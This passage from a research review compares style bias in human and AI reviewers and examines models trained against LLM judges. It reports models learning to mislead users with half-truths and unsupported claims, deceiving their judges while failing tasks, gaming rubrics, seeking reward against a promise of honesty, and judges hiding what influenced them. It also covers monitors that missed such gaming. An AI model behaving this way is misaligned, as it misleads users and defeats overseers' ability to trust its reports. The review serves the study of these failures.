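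The experts resisted this kind of jargon, but the experiment found no clear sign that they were better than other participants at telling good explanations from bad ones. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 on a scale from −3 to 3 and bad ones 0.20, a small gap given that the bad ones explained nothing.

Results can also depend heavily on the example. Väth and colleagues had 887 biology and biochemistry students rate explanations of a single finding on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding irrelevant neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the rating of the bad one. That example alone would suggest that irrelevant neuroscience makes people rate explanations lower, but Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild positive effect among laypeople. Testing an AI reviewer on only one paper could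 mislead in the same way.

Length explains part of the appeal of neuroscience explanations. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found in an experiment with 322 people that longer explanations were more satisfying. Other experiments that Väth and colleagues cite suggest that length can't account for the whole effect. Michael et al. (2013) combined an earlier experiment with ten of their own and found that adding a brain image to an article had little or no influence on whether people agreed with its conclusions.

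### Plain prose and faulty English

The closest human equivalent of the rewriting experiments on AI reviewers is Armstrong's *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (1980). Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers with shorter words and sentences, and also made harder versions of two of them. The originals had a Gunning Fog index between 14 and 17, the easy versions between 7 and 11, and the difficult ones about 21. He asked 32 management academics, most of whom had refereed for journals, to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7. Each saw one version of each passage, without the authors' names.

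| Passage | Easy | Original | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cort and Dominguez | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Armstrong | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Kotler and Connor | 3.5 | 3.6 | – |
| Parkan and Warren | 2.9 | 4.6 | – |

The easy versions averaged 3.3 and the originals 4.1. Armstrong concluded that less readable articles impress academics, but both difficult versions scored slightly below the originals. The readers seem to have marked down unusually simple prose without rewarding unusually hard prose. AI reviewers similarly penalised heavy hedging far more than they rewarded extra confidence.

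The evidence is weak, because one passage accounts for much of the gap and each version had only about 10 to 16 readers. Armstrong also simplified the passages partly by cutting adverbs and adjectives, which could have removed qualifications that matter to a careful reader. He reports no independent check that the simplified versions kept the original content.

Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, tested whether non-standard English affects how scholars rate the scientific quality of an abstract. They prepared a standard and a non-standard version of each of four abstracts on speech, language and writing. To make the non-standard versions, Chinese speakers translated the abstracts into Chinese and back, and the researchers then corrected any changes to the science. These versions lacked some articles and used unusual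 tenses but were meant to remain easy to understand. Scholars rated each abstract on five levels, from "fundamentally unacceptable" to "top level".

The versions in non-standard English received lower ratings, but the result was barely significant ($p = 0.048$). Only 53 people rated abstracts, and because of a fault in the survey, half the participants saw all four in standard English. Three simpler analyses gave $p$-values from 0.064 to 0.209. The analysis the researchers consider most appropriate gave 0.033, but they chose it after seeing the data. They also didn't check whether readers understood both versions equally well.

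AI judges also marked down visible errors in student essays but hardly reacted to fluent non-native phrasing in research papers. The evidence on human reviewers is too weak to show whether they do the same.

### An actor's lecture and a hoax paper

In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had an actor give a lecture on game theory and its use in training doctors, a subject he knew nothing about. As Armstrong recounts, the actor had an impressive fictitious biography as "Dr. Fox" and filled an hour with contradictions, invalid arguments and irrelevant jokes. The 55 listeners, over three sessions, included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators. On the whole they found the lecture clear and stimulating, and none of them noticed that it was nonsense.

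The hypothesis behind the Doctor Fox experiment, as Knight (1977) gives it in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, is that a sufficiently impressive lecture can leave experienced students satisfied that they have learned, even if its content is meaningless. *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) tested this with the original film. The lecture entertained students and they again rated it well, but when asked directly, they didn't think they had learned anything from it.

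A more informative follow-up, whose abstract Discover reprints, varied both the content of a lecture and how engagingly the speaker delivered it. 207 students rated the lecture and took a 26-question test on it. When the delivery was dull, lectures with more content got higher ratings, but when it was engaging, the amount of content didn't affect ratings. This pattern would be expected if style hides a lack of substance, and few experiments on AI reviewers could have detected it. However, the engaging lectures may all have been rated close to the top of the scale, which would leave no room for a difference. Students also scored better on the test after engaging lectures, so the higher ratings were partly deserved.

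The best-known written hoax is weaker evidence. In 1996 *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, published an article that the physicist Alan Sokal had deliberately filled with nonsense. It presented physics and mathematics as support for fashionable political ideas. Sokal wanted to know whether a leading journal would publish nonsense that "sounded good" and flattered its editors' beliefs, as quoted in Echenique-Robba (2013), *Some lessons for us scientists (too) from the "Sokal affair"*. According to Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater*, Sokal took the article's publication as a sign of declining rigour in parts of the humanities.

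One acceptance can't support a conclusion that broad. Even if the decision had been randomly sampled from all such decisions, one acceptance in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true acceptance rate as low as 3 percent. Sokal also didn't submit a plainly worded version for comparison, so it's unclear whether the editors liked the technical language, the politics or the idea of a physicist writing for them. In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Sokal acknowledges that the editors couldn't assess the technical parts. The hoax therefore shows that nonsense can get past editors who don't consult an expert, but not how often this happens or how much the jargon helped.

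### Mathiness

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) argues that equations can impress machine learning reviewers, although Eriksson's results suggest that these reviewers should be hard to impress with mathematics because they usually know a good deal of it. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague advised him to put more equations in a paper, because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of technical depth even when they are hard to decipher.

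Lipton and Steinhardt use the economist Paul Romer's term "mathiness" for writing that mixes formal and ordinary language without making clear how one supports the other. Vague definitions can then hide problems in the theory, and the appearance of depth can make weak arguments in the prose seem stronger. For example, the invented quiz study could include a proof that the average of a random sample approaches the true average as the sample grows. The theorem is correct, but it wouldn't help show that quizzes work or that eighty pupils are enough.

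Their example of an unnecessary theorem comes from the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. Training changes a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its error, and the paper gave experimental evidence that Adam does this well. It also offered a theorem about convergence, meaning that the steps approach the best possible result, for convex error functions. A function $f$ is convex if, for any points $x$ and $y$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

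$$f(tx + (1-t)y) \le t f(x) + (1-t) f(y)$$

A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so a method that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a valley above the lowest point. The error of a neural network usually isn't convex, so the theorem didn't cover Adam's main use, which is training neural networks. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but Adam's good results in practice had never depended on it.

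The example shows that a theorem can add authority to a paper without supporting its main claim. Lipton and Steinhardt admit to the same habit, citing an earlier paper by Steinhardt in which a technical discussion had little to do with the proposed method. But the example doesn't show that the theorem influenced any reviewer. They offer their essay as a contribution to a debate, and it includes no experiment on reviewers.

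Their experience can be reconciled with Eriksson's results if mathematical training protects people against nonsense but not against plausible padding. His equation was unrelated to the research, so anyone comfortable with symbols could dismiss it at once. A spurious theorem is about the right subject, and a reviewer may need hours to see that it contributes nothing.

### When complex prose became cheap

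Complex prose is no longer a reliable sign of a good paper. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. They studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which together cover most academic fields.

To identify AI-assisted papers, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the word frequencies of the originals and rewrites, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts. They then checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

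The reversal appeared in all three archives and remained after the researchers controlled for subject and month. It also appeared when they replaced the readability index with syllables per word, the share of clauses built on "-ing" verbs, or the amount of promotional language. AI-assisted abstracts were more complex on average in every archive.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. But if these papers were less likely to be published, the language can't have fooled referees very well. Referees may have noticed that the research was weak despite the prose. Alternatively, they may have recognised the prose as machine-written and marked it down regardless of the research, which would also be a style bias. The most complex of the abstracts flagged by the detector may also be those in which a model wrote the most, in which case complexity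 would partly measure how much the authors had relied on AI.

The observation period was also short. A paper posted in early 2024 had only a few months to appear in print, and many journals take longer than that to decide. The matching pattern in referees' scores at ICLR 2024 matters because it doesn't depend on publication delays.

### Did the reviewers change, or the papers?

Human reviewers could stop favouring complex abstracts because their preferences have changed or because complex papers have become worse. Zheng used an AI reviewer that never changed to separate these possibilities. For each year, Zheng calculated a coefficient, $\beta$, which gives how many standard deviations higher a paper's score was if its abstract had one standard deviation more long general words. The change in human preferences is then

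$$P = \Delta\beta_{\text{human}} - \Delta\beta_{\text{AI}}$$

where $\Delta$ means the change over time. Subtracting the AI reviewer's change is meant to remove the effect of changes in the papers.

| ICLR round | Human coefficient | AI coefficient | Average use of long general words (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.142 | 0.080 | 32.7 |
| 2019 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 33.4 |
| 2020 | 0.018 | 0.101 | 34.3 |
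| 2021 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 34.9 |
| 2022 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 35.7 |
| 2023 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 36.3 |
| 2024 | 0.024 | 0.063 | 40.7 |
| 2025 | −0.015 | 0.082 | 43.2 |

Between 2018–2020 and 2023–2025, the human coefficient fell by 0.0485 and the AI coefficient by 0.0076, so $P$ is about −0.04. Zheng used the abstracts that reviewers originally saw. In a sample of submissions, the share whose abstracts later changed rose from 12 percent in 2018 to 72 percent in 2021. Using the original versions made the human decline slightly steeper.

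The decline is probably real, but it isn't clear that ChatGPT caused it. Long words became much more common only in the 2024 round, a year after the human coefficient dropped close to zero. Zheng suggests that reviewers adapted before authors did, since people reviewed the 2023 papers after ChatGPT's release. But ICLR released its first reviews of those papers in early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out.

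Zheng also checked whether the change began before ChatGPT. Over 2018–2021, the human trend relative to the AI trend was −0.0129 per year, which was steeper than the −0.0100 for the whole period but not statistically significant. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether reviewers' preferences were stable or already changing. The decline was much steeper over 2022–2025, at −0.0353 per year, so language models could still have accelerated it.

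The subtraction also works only if changes in the papers affect people and the AI reviewer in similar ways. Suppose AI tools led to more papers with complex prose and weak research, and people noticed the weakness but the AI reviewer didn't. The human coefficient would fall and the AI coefficient would stay the same, even if people's taste in prose hadn't changed. Zheng's random word lists can't rule this out, because random words may have no link to AI-assisted writing. The result would still favour the human reviewers, but because they judged the research better, not because they had become more sceptical of long words.

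Two opposite tendencies, like those Kusumegi and colleagues found, could also cancel out in the average. If complexity raised scores by 0.06 standard deviations for two thirds of papers and lowered them by 0.12 for the AI-assisted third, the overall coefficient would be about zero. That could explain the figures for 2024 and 2025 but not for 2023, when authors didn't yet have ChatGPT.

### Comparing people with AI

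The few studies that compare AI and people on the same texts, including Zheng's, suggest that AI responds more to visible features. In the UK research assessment, ChatGPT's scores correlated more strongly with complexity than expert scores did. Most of the AI judges in Soumik's study preferred formatted answers more often than people did. However, Zheng's study and the UK comparison are observational, and Soumik's study was very small.

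Other features have been tested only on AI reviewers or only on humans. Macharla Vasu and colleagues didn't give their confident and tentative papers to human reviewers, who might also penalise a paper that hedges every few lines. No one appears to have given Eriksson's two abstracts to a current AI reviewer, although this would take minutes. The test would also need new abstracts, because a model's training data may include descriptions of the original experiment.

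Most participants in the human experiments were students, laypeople or readers from other fields, and those groups were the most easily impressed. A conference that used AI reviewers would be replacing specialists, so it should compare the AI with specialists. Irrelevant neuroscience stopped impressing people once they had about a doctorate's level of knowledge in the field. A current AI reviewer may know as much about neuroscience as those experts, but no one has tested whether that knowledge protects it in the same way.

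The AI reviewer in Zheng's study kept its old preferences because the design held it fixed, whereas developers replace real models every few months. The study therefore doesn't establish that only people can adapt to signals that are easy to produce. In the more recent experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, richer vocabulary and syntax had almost no effect on AI reviewers' scores. Human reviewers adapt without retraining, but their preference for long words took several years to disappear at ICLR, and there is no comparable evidence about equations or confident claims.

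## What happens when models are trained or selected by such judges

A judge's small preference for style matters more when someone uses its scores to choose between many texts or to train the model that writes them. Each choice favours whatever the judge rewards, and training repeats the choice thousands of times. In several experiments, models received higher and higher scores from the judge used to train them, while stronger graders rated their answers worse. Most of these models were small, and none of the experiments trained a model to write research papers.

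### Keeping the best of sixteen

A simple invented model shows how selection works. Suppose that a judge scores every text by the rule

$$\text{score} = q + b s$$

where $q$ is the text's quality, $s$ is how impressive its style is, and $b$ is how much the judge cares about style. Quality and style are unrelated, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone produces 16 texts and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the winner's expected quality and style are

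$$E[q] = \frac{1.77}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}, \qquad E[s] = \frac{1.77\,b}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

| Weight on style ($b$) | Winner's quality | Winner's style | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.18 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |

When $b$ is 0.5, the winner is 11 percent worse than the text an unbiased judge would have chosen, but its score is higher. When $b$ is 0.1, roughly the strength of the link Zheng found between long words and an AI reviewer's scores, the winner is less than 1 percent worse. A slightly biased judge can therefore still choose well among 16 different research ideas.

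If all 16 texts are instead rewrites of one paper that change only its style, every version has the same quality, and the whole gain in score comes from style. The winner's style averages 1.77, which adds 0.88 points to the score when $b$ is 0.5 and 0.18 points when it is 0.1.

Most real cases fall in between. If quality varied a quarter as much as style, and $b$ were 0.5, style would account for 80 percent of the winner's lead. This could happen late in training, when a model has already made the easy improvements and its answers to the same question are about equally good.

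The model leaves out random variation in the judge's scores. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would lower the winner's quality from 1.58 to 1.44, because some winners would win by luck. The model also assumes that more style always earns more credit, although a real judge may penalise excessive style. Style and quality are often related, too. If good researchers also write more technically, choosing technical prose also selects for some quality.

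The model's most important omission is that style can come at the expense of quality, for instance when a writer fills a page with impressive claims instead of checking them. In the model, adding candidates always improves the winner's quality, however slowly, but in training experiments quality often rises and then falls.

### How training magnifies a small preference

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making its high-scoring answers more likely in future. Several of the studies below used a method called GRPO, which has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares each score with the others. If answer $i$ receives reward $R_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the strength of the push towards that answer depends on

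$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Dividing by $\sigma$ can turn a slight bias into a strong training signal. Suppose that 16 answers are equally good, but eight contain more jargon and score 0.85 instead of 0.80. The mean is 0.825 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so $A_i$ is 1 for the answers with more jargon and −1 for the others. These values would be the same if eight answers were right and scored 0.9 and the other eight were wrong and scored 0.1. Differences in quality and noise would usually hide such a small bias on a single question, but over thousands of questions the noise averages out and a consistent bias remains.

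Selection can have similar effects without changing a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly altered an AI agent to increase a judge's score. The program ended up exploiting the judge's sensitivity to keywords without being directed to it, because imitating the right vocabulary was an easier way to raise the score than becoming more precise.

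### More convincing, but no more correct

Some of the earliest clear evidence comes from models trained to please people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. To imitate human judgement, the rewards for answers came from models trained to predict people's ratings, and the rewards for programs came from two easy tests like those people tend to write.

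New human readers then judged the outputs, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, though these were hardly more correct. With one of the rewards used to train the model on questions, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

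The question-answering model had begun to select or invent evidence for wrong answers, and the programs had become harder to read. Readers with more time might have caught more of the errors, and both models are now very old. But the model was persuasive even to these readers, whose ratings had not been used to train it.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM in place of human raters. A small model acted as a shop assistant that knew each product's features, and a simulated shopper had to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B rated the assistant straight after each conversation, before the shopper could find out whether the product was suitable. As training went on, the ratings rose but the shoppers' real benefit fell below zero, so on average they would have been better off buying nothing. The researchers describe this as learning from human feedback, but the assistant was in effect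 trained against an LLM judge.

In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group studied how these assistants' language had changed. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard for the truth. The group counted four habits: empty rhetoric, which sounds persuasive but has no content; weasel words, which avoid a firm claim; paltering, which uses true statements to mislead; and unverified claims. The table shows how many percentage points the share of replies with each habit rose on three sets of tasks. The last column estimates how each habit affected a shopper's benefit after training, on a scale from −1 to 1.

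| Habit | Shopping | Other assistant roles | Political questions | Effect on shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 | −0.53 |

The increases were much smaller outside the shop setting in which the assistants had been trained. Empty rhetoric, the habit most like formal trappings, became much more common but didn't measurably harm shoppers' decisions. The harm came from misleading half-truths and unsupported claims. When the assistant didn't know whether a product had the feature a shopper wanted, it said the product had it in 20.9 percent of cases before training and 84.5 percent afterwards. When it knew the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent.

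After training, the assistant's claims to shoppers followed what it appeared to believe much less closely, so it hadn't simply lost track of the facts. The researchers estimated those beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions about the products and using the probabilities of its answers.

Another LLM, o3-mini, identified the four habits, and its labels matched the human raters' majority view in 70 to 90 percent of cases. The raters often disagreed, so the exact increases are uncertain. The rise in weasel words also shows that training doesn't always lead to the same style. Vague wording helped satisfy simulated shoppers, but the AI reviewers in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment gave lower scores to papers with many hedges. A model trained against those reviewers might learn to leave out its caveats.

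### When the judge's score and quality part ways

Many developers now train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as "mentions the side effects of the drug". An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites an earlier finding that the gap between a learned scoring model's score and true quality grows as training optimizes the score more strongly. Recent experiments have found the same pattern with rubrics.

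In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude is a stronger judge but costs about 20 times as much, so developers seldom use such a model to grade every answer in training. The scores Claude gave peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, Claude's scores fell from 67.5 to about 46 percent.

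If GPT-4o-mini had overrated every answer equally, its scores would still have risen and fallen with quality, so they would not have diverged from Claude's. The scores could also have diverged because Claude's errors changed as the model's writing changed. To check this, Yang and colleagues examined the answers and found that they had become more alike and more formulaic, which is consistent with the model having learned easy ways to score well with GPT-4o-mini.

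Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a panel to check the training judge's decisions. At regular points in training, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

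Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. In about a fifth of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the answer addressed the right topic but didn't make the precise claim the criterion required. A model could therefore gain marks by using the right terms without making the required claim.

Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge still improved the model on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model's score rose until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. Stopping at step 200 would have kept the whole gain, but no one could have told when to stop from GPT-4o-mini's own scores.

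A better judge didn't fully solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. After a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

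The rubrics may explain this, since about 90 percent of their weight rewarded answers for including something and only 9 percent penalised errors or other faults. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. They also had time for only one training run in each setting, and their panel consisted of language models that may miss the same faults as the training judges.

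### Adding a known style bias

Those experiments don't isolate style, because the judges made many kinds of mistake. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did so by giving a judge a bias on purpose. Their reward has the same form as the invented rule for choosing among 16 texts:

$$\text{reward} = \text{ordinary judge's score} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus}$$

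The bonus was 1 if the answer had a chosen feature and 0 if it didn't. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model using the bonus for each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

In six of the eight runs, the reward kept climbing while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never exploited the bias, possibly because it rarely produced the feature by chance. The table shows the six runs and, for comparison, training without a bonus. An odds ratio above 1 means that, early in training, the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

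| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

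Before training, the model scored 31.7 on the instructions benchmark and 42.8 on the health benchmark. All three biases left its instructions score lower than before training. Only self-praise did the same to its health score, which still improved under the other two biases, but by less than it would have without them.

This is good evidence that rewarding style can harm a model's work, because the bonus was the only planned difference between the runs. But the bonus was far larger than most style biases measured in real judges. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as successful if the ordinary judge scored it above 0.5, so the bonus alone was as large as the difference between failure and success.

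The model usually started exploiting a feature sooner if the feature was already common in good answers. Training for quality made such features more frequent, which gave the model more chances to earn the bonus. Jargon and formal notation often accompany good research, so a model might learn to overuse them quite early. This is an inference from six runs with other features, and nobody has tested it directly.

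### When the stronger judge is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used the model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some of these judges scored answers immediately, while others reasoned first. After fine-tuning, both kinds agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers.

All the models trained against judges that scored immediately ended up with high scores from their own judge but falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the fall. High agreement on a fixed set of answers therefore doesn't show that a judge is safe to train against, because training produces answers unlike those in the set.

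Models trained against the best reasoning judges seemed to do much better, since gpt-oss-120b also gave them higher scores. But when the researchers read answers from the most successful model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it was failing to do the tasks and deceiving the judges about it. They read more than 100 answers, and all used the same approach. This approach also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the Llama model scored 89.6 percent, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2 percent.

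Two judges can therefore agree and both be wrong. For this reason, a fall in an independent judge's scores, like the one Yang and colleagues found, is more informative than a rise. Training is unlikely to reward a model for looking worse to an independent judge, so a fall probably reflects a real decline. A rise could mean better work or a trick that fools both judges. In this case, reading a few answers was enough to tell the difference, but it might not be if the answers were plausible research papers.

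### Reward-seeking

A model can overuse jargon just because training reinforced the habit, even if it has no information about the grader. A reward-seeking model instead changes its behaviour according to what it predicts the grader will reward. If it predicted that one reviewer would like equations and another would dislike them, it would write differently for each.

The two are hard to tell apart when the grader wants the same things as users and developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership or users preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents,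 the preferences were reversed. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy shows the behaviour and $R_2$ is how often the second does, then

$$\text{gap} = R_1 - R_2$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified that party.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke it 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. When choosing between coding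 styles with no right answer, the model also followed the grader's preference more often as training continued.

A separate experiment compared gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary version and 86 for the one trained to cheat.

These results don't show that OpenAI's released models behave this way, since the o3 versions predate safety training. The results also come mostly from coding tasks, and the grader in the documents was an automated code checker rather than an LLM judge. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking, because paying attention to the grader works in many tasks, but the o3 trend comes from a single training run.

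Reward-seeking would make tests of a model's behaviour less reliable. A model that is honest because it believes graders reward honesty gets the same test results as one that is honest for other reasons. The two could behave very differently when no one is grading them, or when the grader can't tell what is true.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

One way to supervise an AI judge is to read its explanations, but judges often leave out things that influenced them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges choose between two answers and briefly explain each choice. They used 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative writing. They added a label after each answer that was unrelated to its content, such as its date or whether its author was educated. They then swapped the labels and asked again.

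Moving the label "2025" from one piece of creative writing to the other changed how often judges chose a given piece, by between 9 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. Four of the six judges never mentioned the dates in their explanations, and the other two did so in at most 5 percent of cases. On factual questions, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates.

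The two exceptions were Gemma 3 and Qwen3 on factual questions, where they mentioned the dates in 46 and 57 percent of their explanations, respectively. Their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the label didn't stop it from influencing them. *The Silent Judge*, an earlier study of two judges by Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, also found that explanations almost never mentioned such labels.

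A date can be relevant, because a scientific explanation from 1950 could well be out of date. A judge that marked an explanation down for that reason could be right, but it should have said so. The instructions also asked for only a short reason, which may have led judges to leave out minor influences. All six models are now old, and a newer judge that reasons at length before choosing might reveal more.

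Even so, a judge's explanation is a weak check on its score because it usually sounds plausible whether or not it is true. Suppose a judge gives the quiz study a higher score when it includes the equation, and praises its "rigorous analysis". An overseer would see nothing wrong with that comment without knowing that the plain version of the same study scored lower. An explanation that mentions an irrelevant feature is a warning sign, but the absence of any mention is only weak evidence that the feature didn't affect the score.

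Longer reasoning can be incomplete too. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the o3 versions discussed the grader in 30 to 32 percent of cases but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Marioriyad and colleagues tested labels, not jargon or confident wording, so we can only infer that judges would mention style just as rarely. That inference seems fairly safe, since a date is much easier to identify as an influence than the tone of a whole paper.

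### Using models to oversee other models' research

Suppose a company uses one AI system to test a new model for dangerous behaviour and write a report, and another to review the report. If the writer was trained to get high scores from similar reviewers, a high score is weaker evidence that the report is sound. The experiments with rubrics directly show this effect for small models answering medical and scientific questions. It is not known whether the effect is as large for the most capable models and long research reports.

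The danger is probably greatest where the reviewer can't check a claim. Training led the shop assistant to make false or unsupported claims to a shopper who couldn't see the products' features. Similarly, a reviewer who reads only the final report can't see how the tests were run, like the auditors who had to look for hidden errors without records of the work. If a judge can't detect such errors, training against it doesn't discourage them, and confident wording may even increase the reward.

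A second AI reviewer helps only if the same tricks don't fool it. The model that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 shows that a trick can transfer between models from the same company. Some tricks may still fail on another company's models, and the panel of models from three companies that Mahmoud and colleagues used detected errors that a weaker judge had missed.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. Training against judges usually improved the models at first, a stronger judge gave far fewer false credits, and in two of Wang and colleagues' eight runs the model never exploited the bias. A developer can avoid much of the harm by noticing when scores and quality begin to diverge.

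The problem can be hard to spot in individual answers, because each may look fine on its own. Wang and colleagues tested two automated monitors that read a model's outputs one training step at a time, and each missed the problem in three of the six runs. A system that compared outputs from early and late in training found it in all six. An overseer may therefore need to compare a model's latest report with its earlier writing.

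## Whether the judges can be corrected

No tested remedy fully stops style from affecting AI judges' verdicts. Telling a judge to ignore presentation does little, and making it reason first helps some models but leaves most of the bias in place. Panels of different models reduce random error but keep any bias their members share. More promising remedies give the judge something specific to look for, such as a contradiction or a known kind of rhetoric, though each has gaps. Computer proof checkers aren't affected by persuasive wording, but they work only for mathematics and verify only the exact statement in the code.

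### Telling the judge to ignore style

The cheapest remedy is an extra sentence in the instructions. Li, Wang and colleagues tried this in their experiment with rewritten ICLR submissions. Their strict instructions required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the five AI reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Besides technical language, the rewrites varied how assertively authors claimed novelty, how much they stressed favourable results and how broadly they framed their findings. The table shows how many points higher the bolder or more formal version scored than its opposite, on a ten-point scale:

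| What the rewriting changed | Standard instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of novelty | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Emphasis on favourable results | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Breadth of the findings | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Technical language | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The strict instructions lowered the average score of the rewritten papers from 6.30 to 4.93 but didn't narrow any of these gaps. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that strictness has no consistent effect on sensitivity to rhetoric, partly because the average effect of rewriting barely changed (from 0.003 to 0.020 points). The gaps are a better measure of sensitivity, because that average combines rewrites in opposite directions, which largely cancel out. Some gaps may have grown because lower scores left more room to rise. The gaps may also be partly fair, since the rewriting models could change tables and captions, which can make results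 easier to follow.

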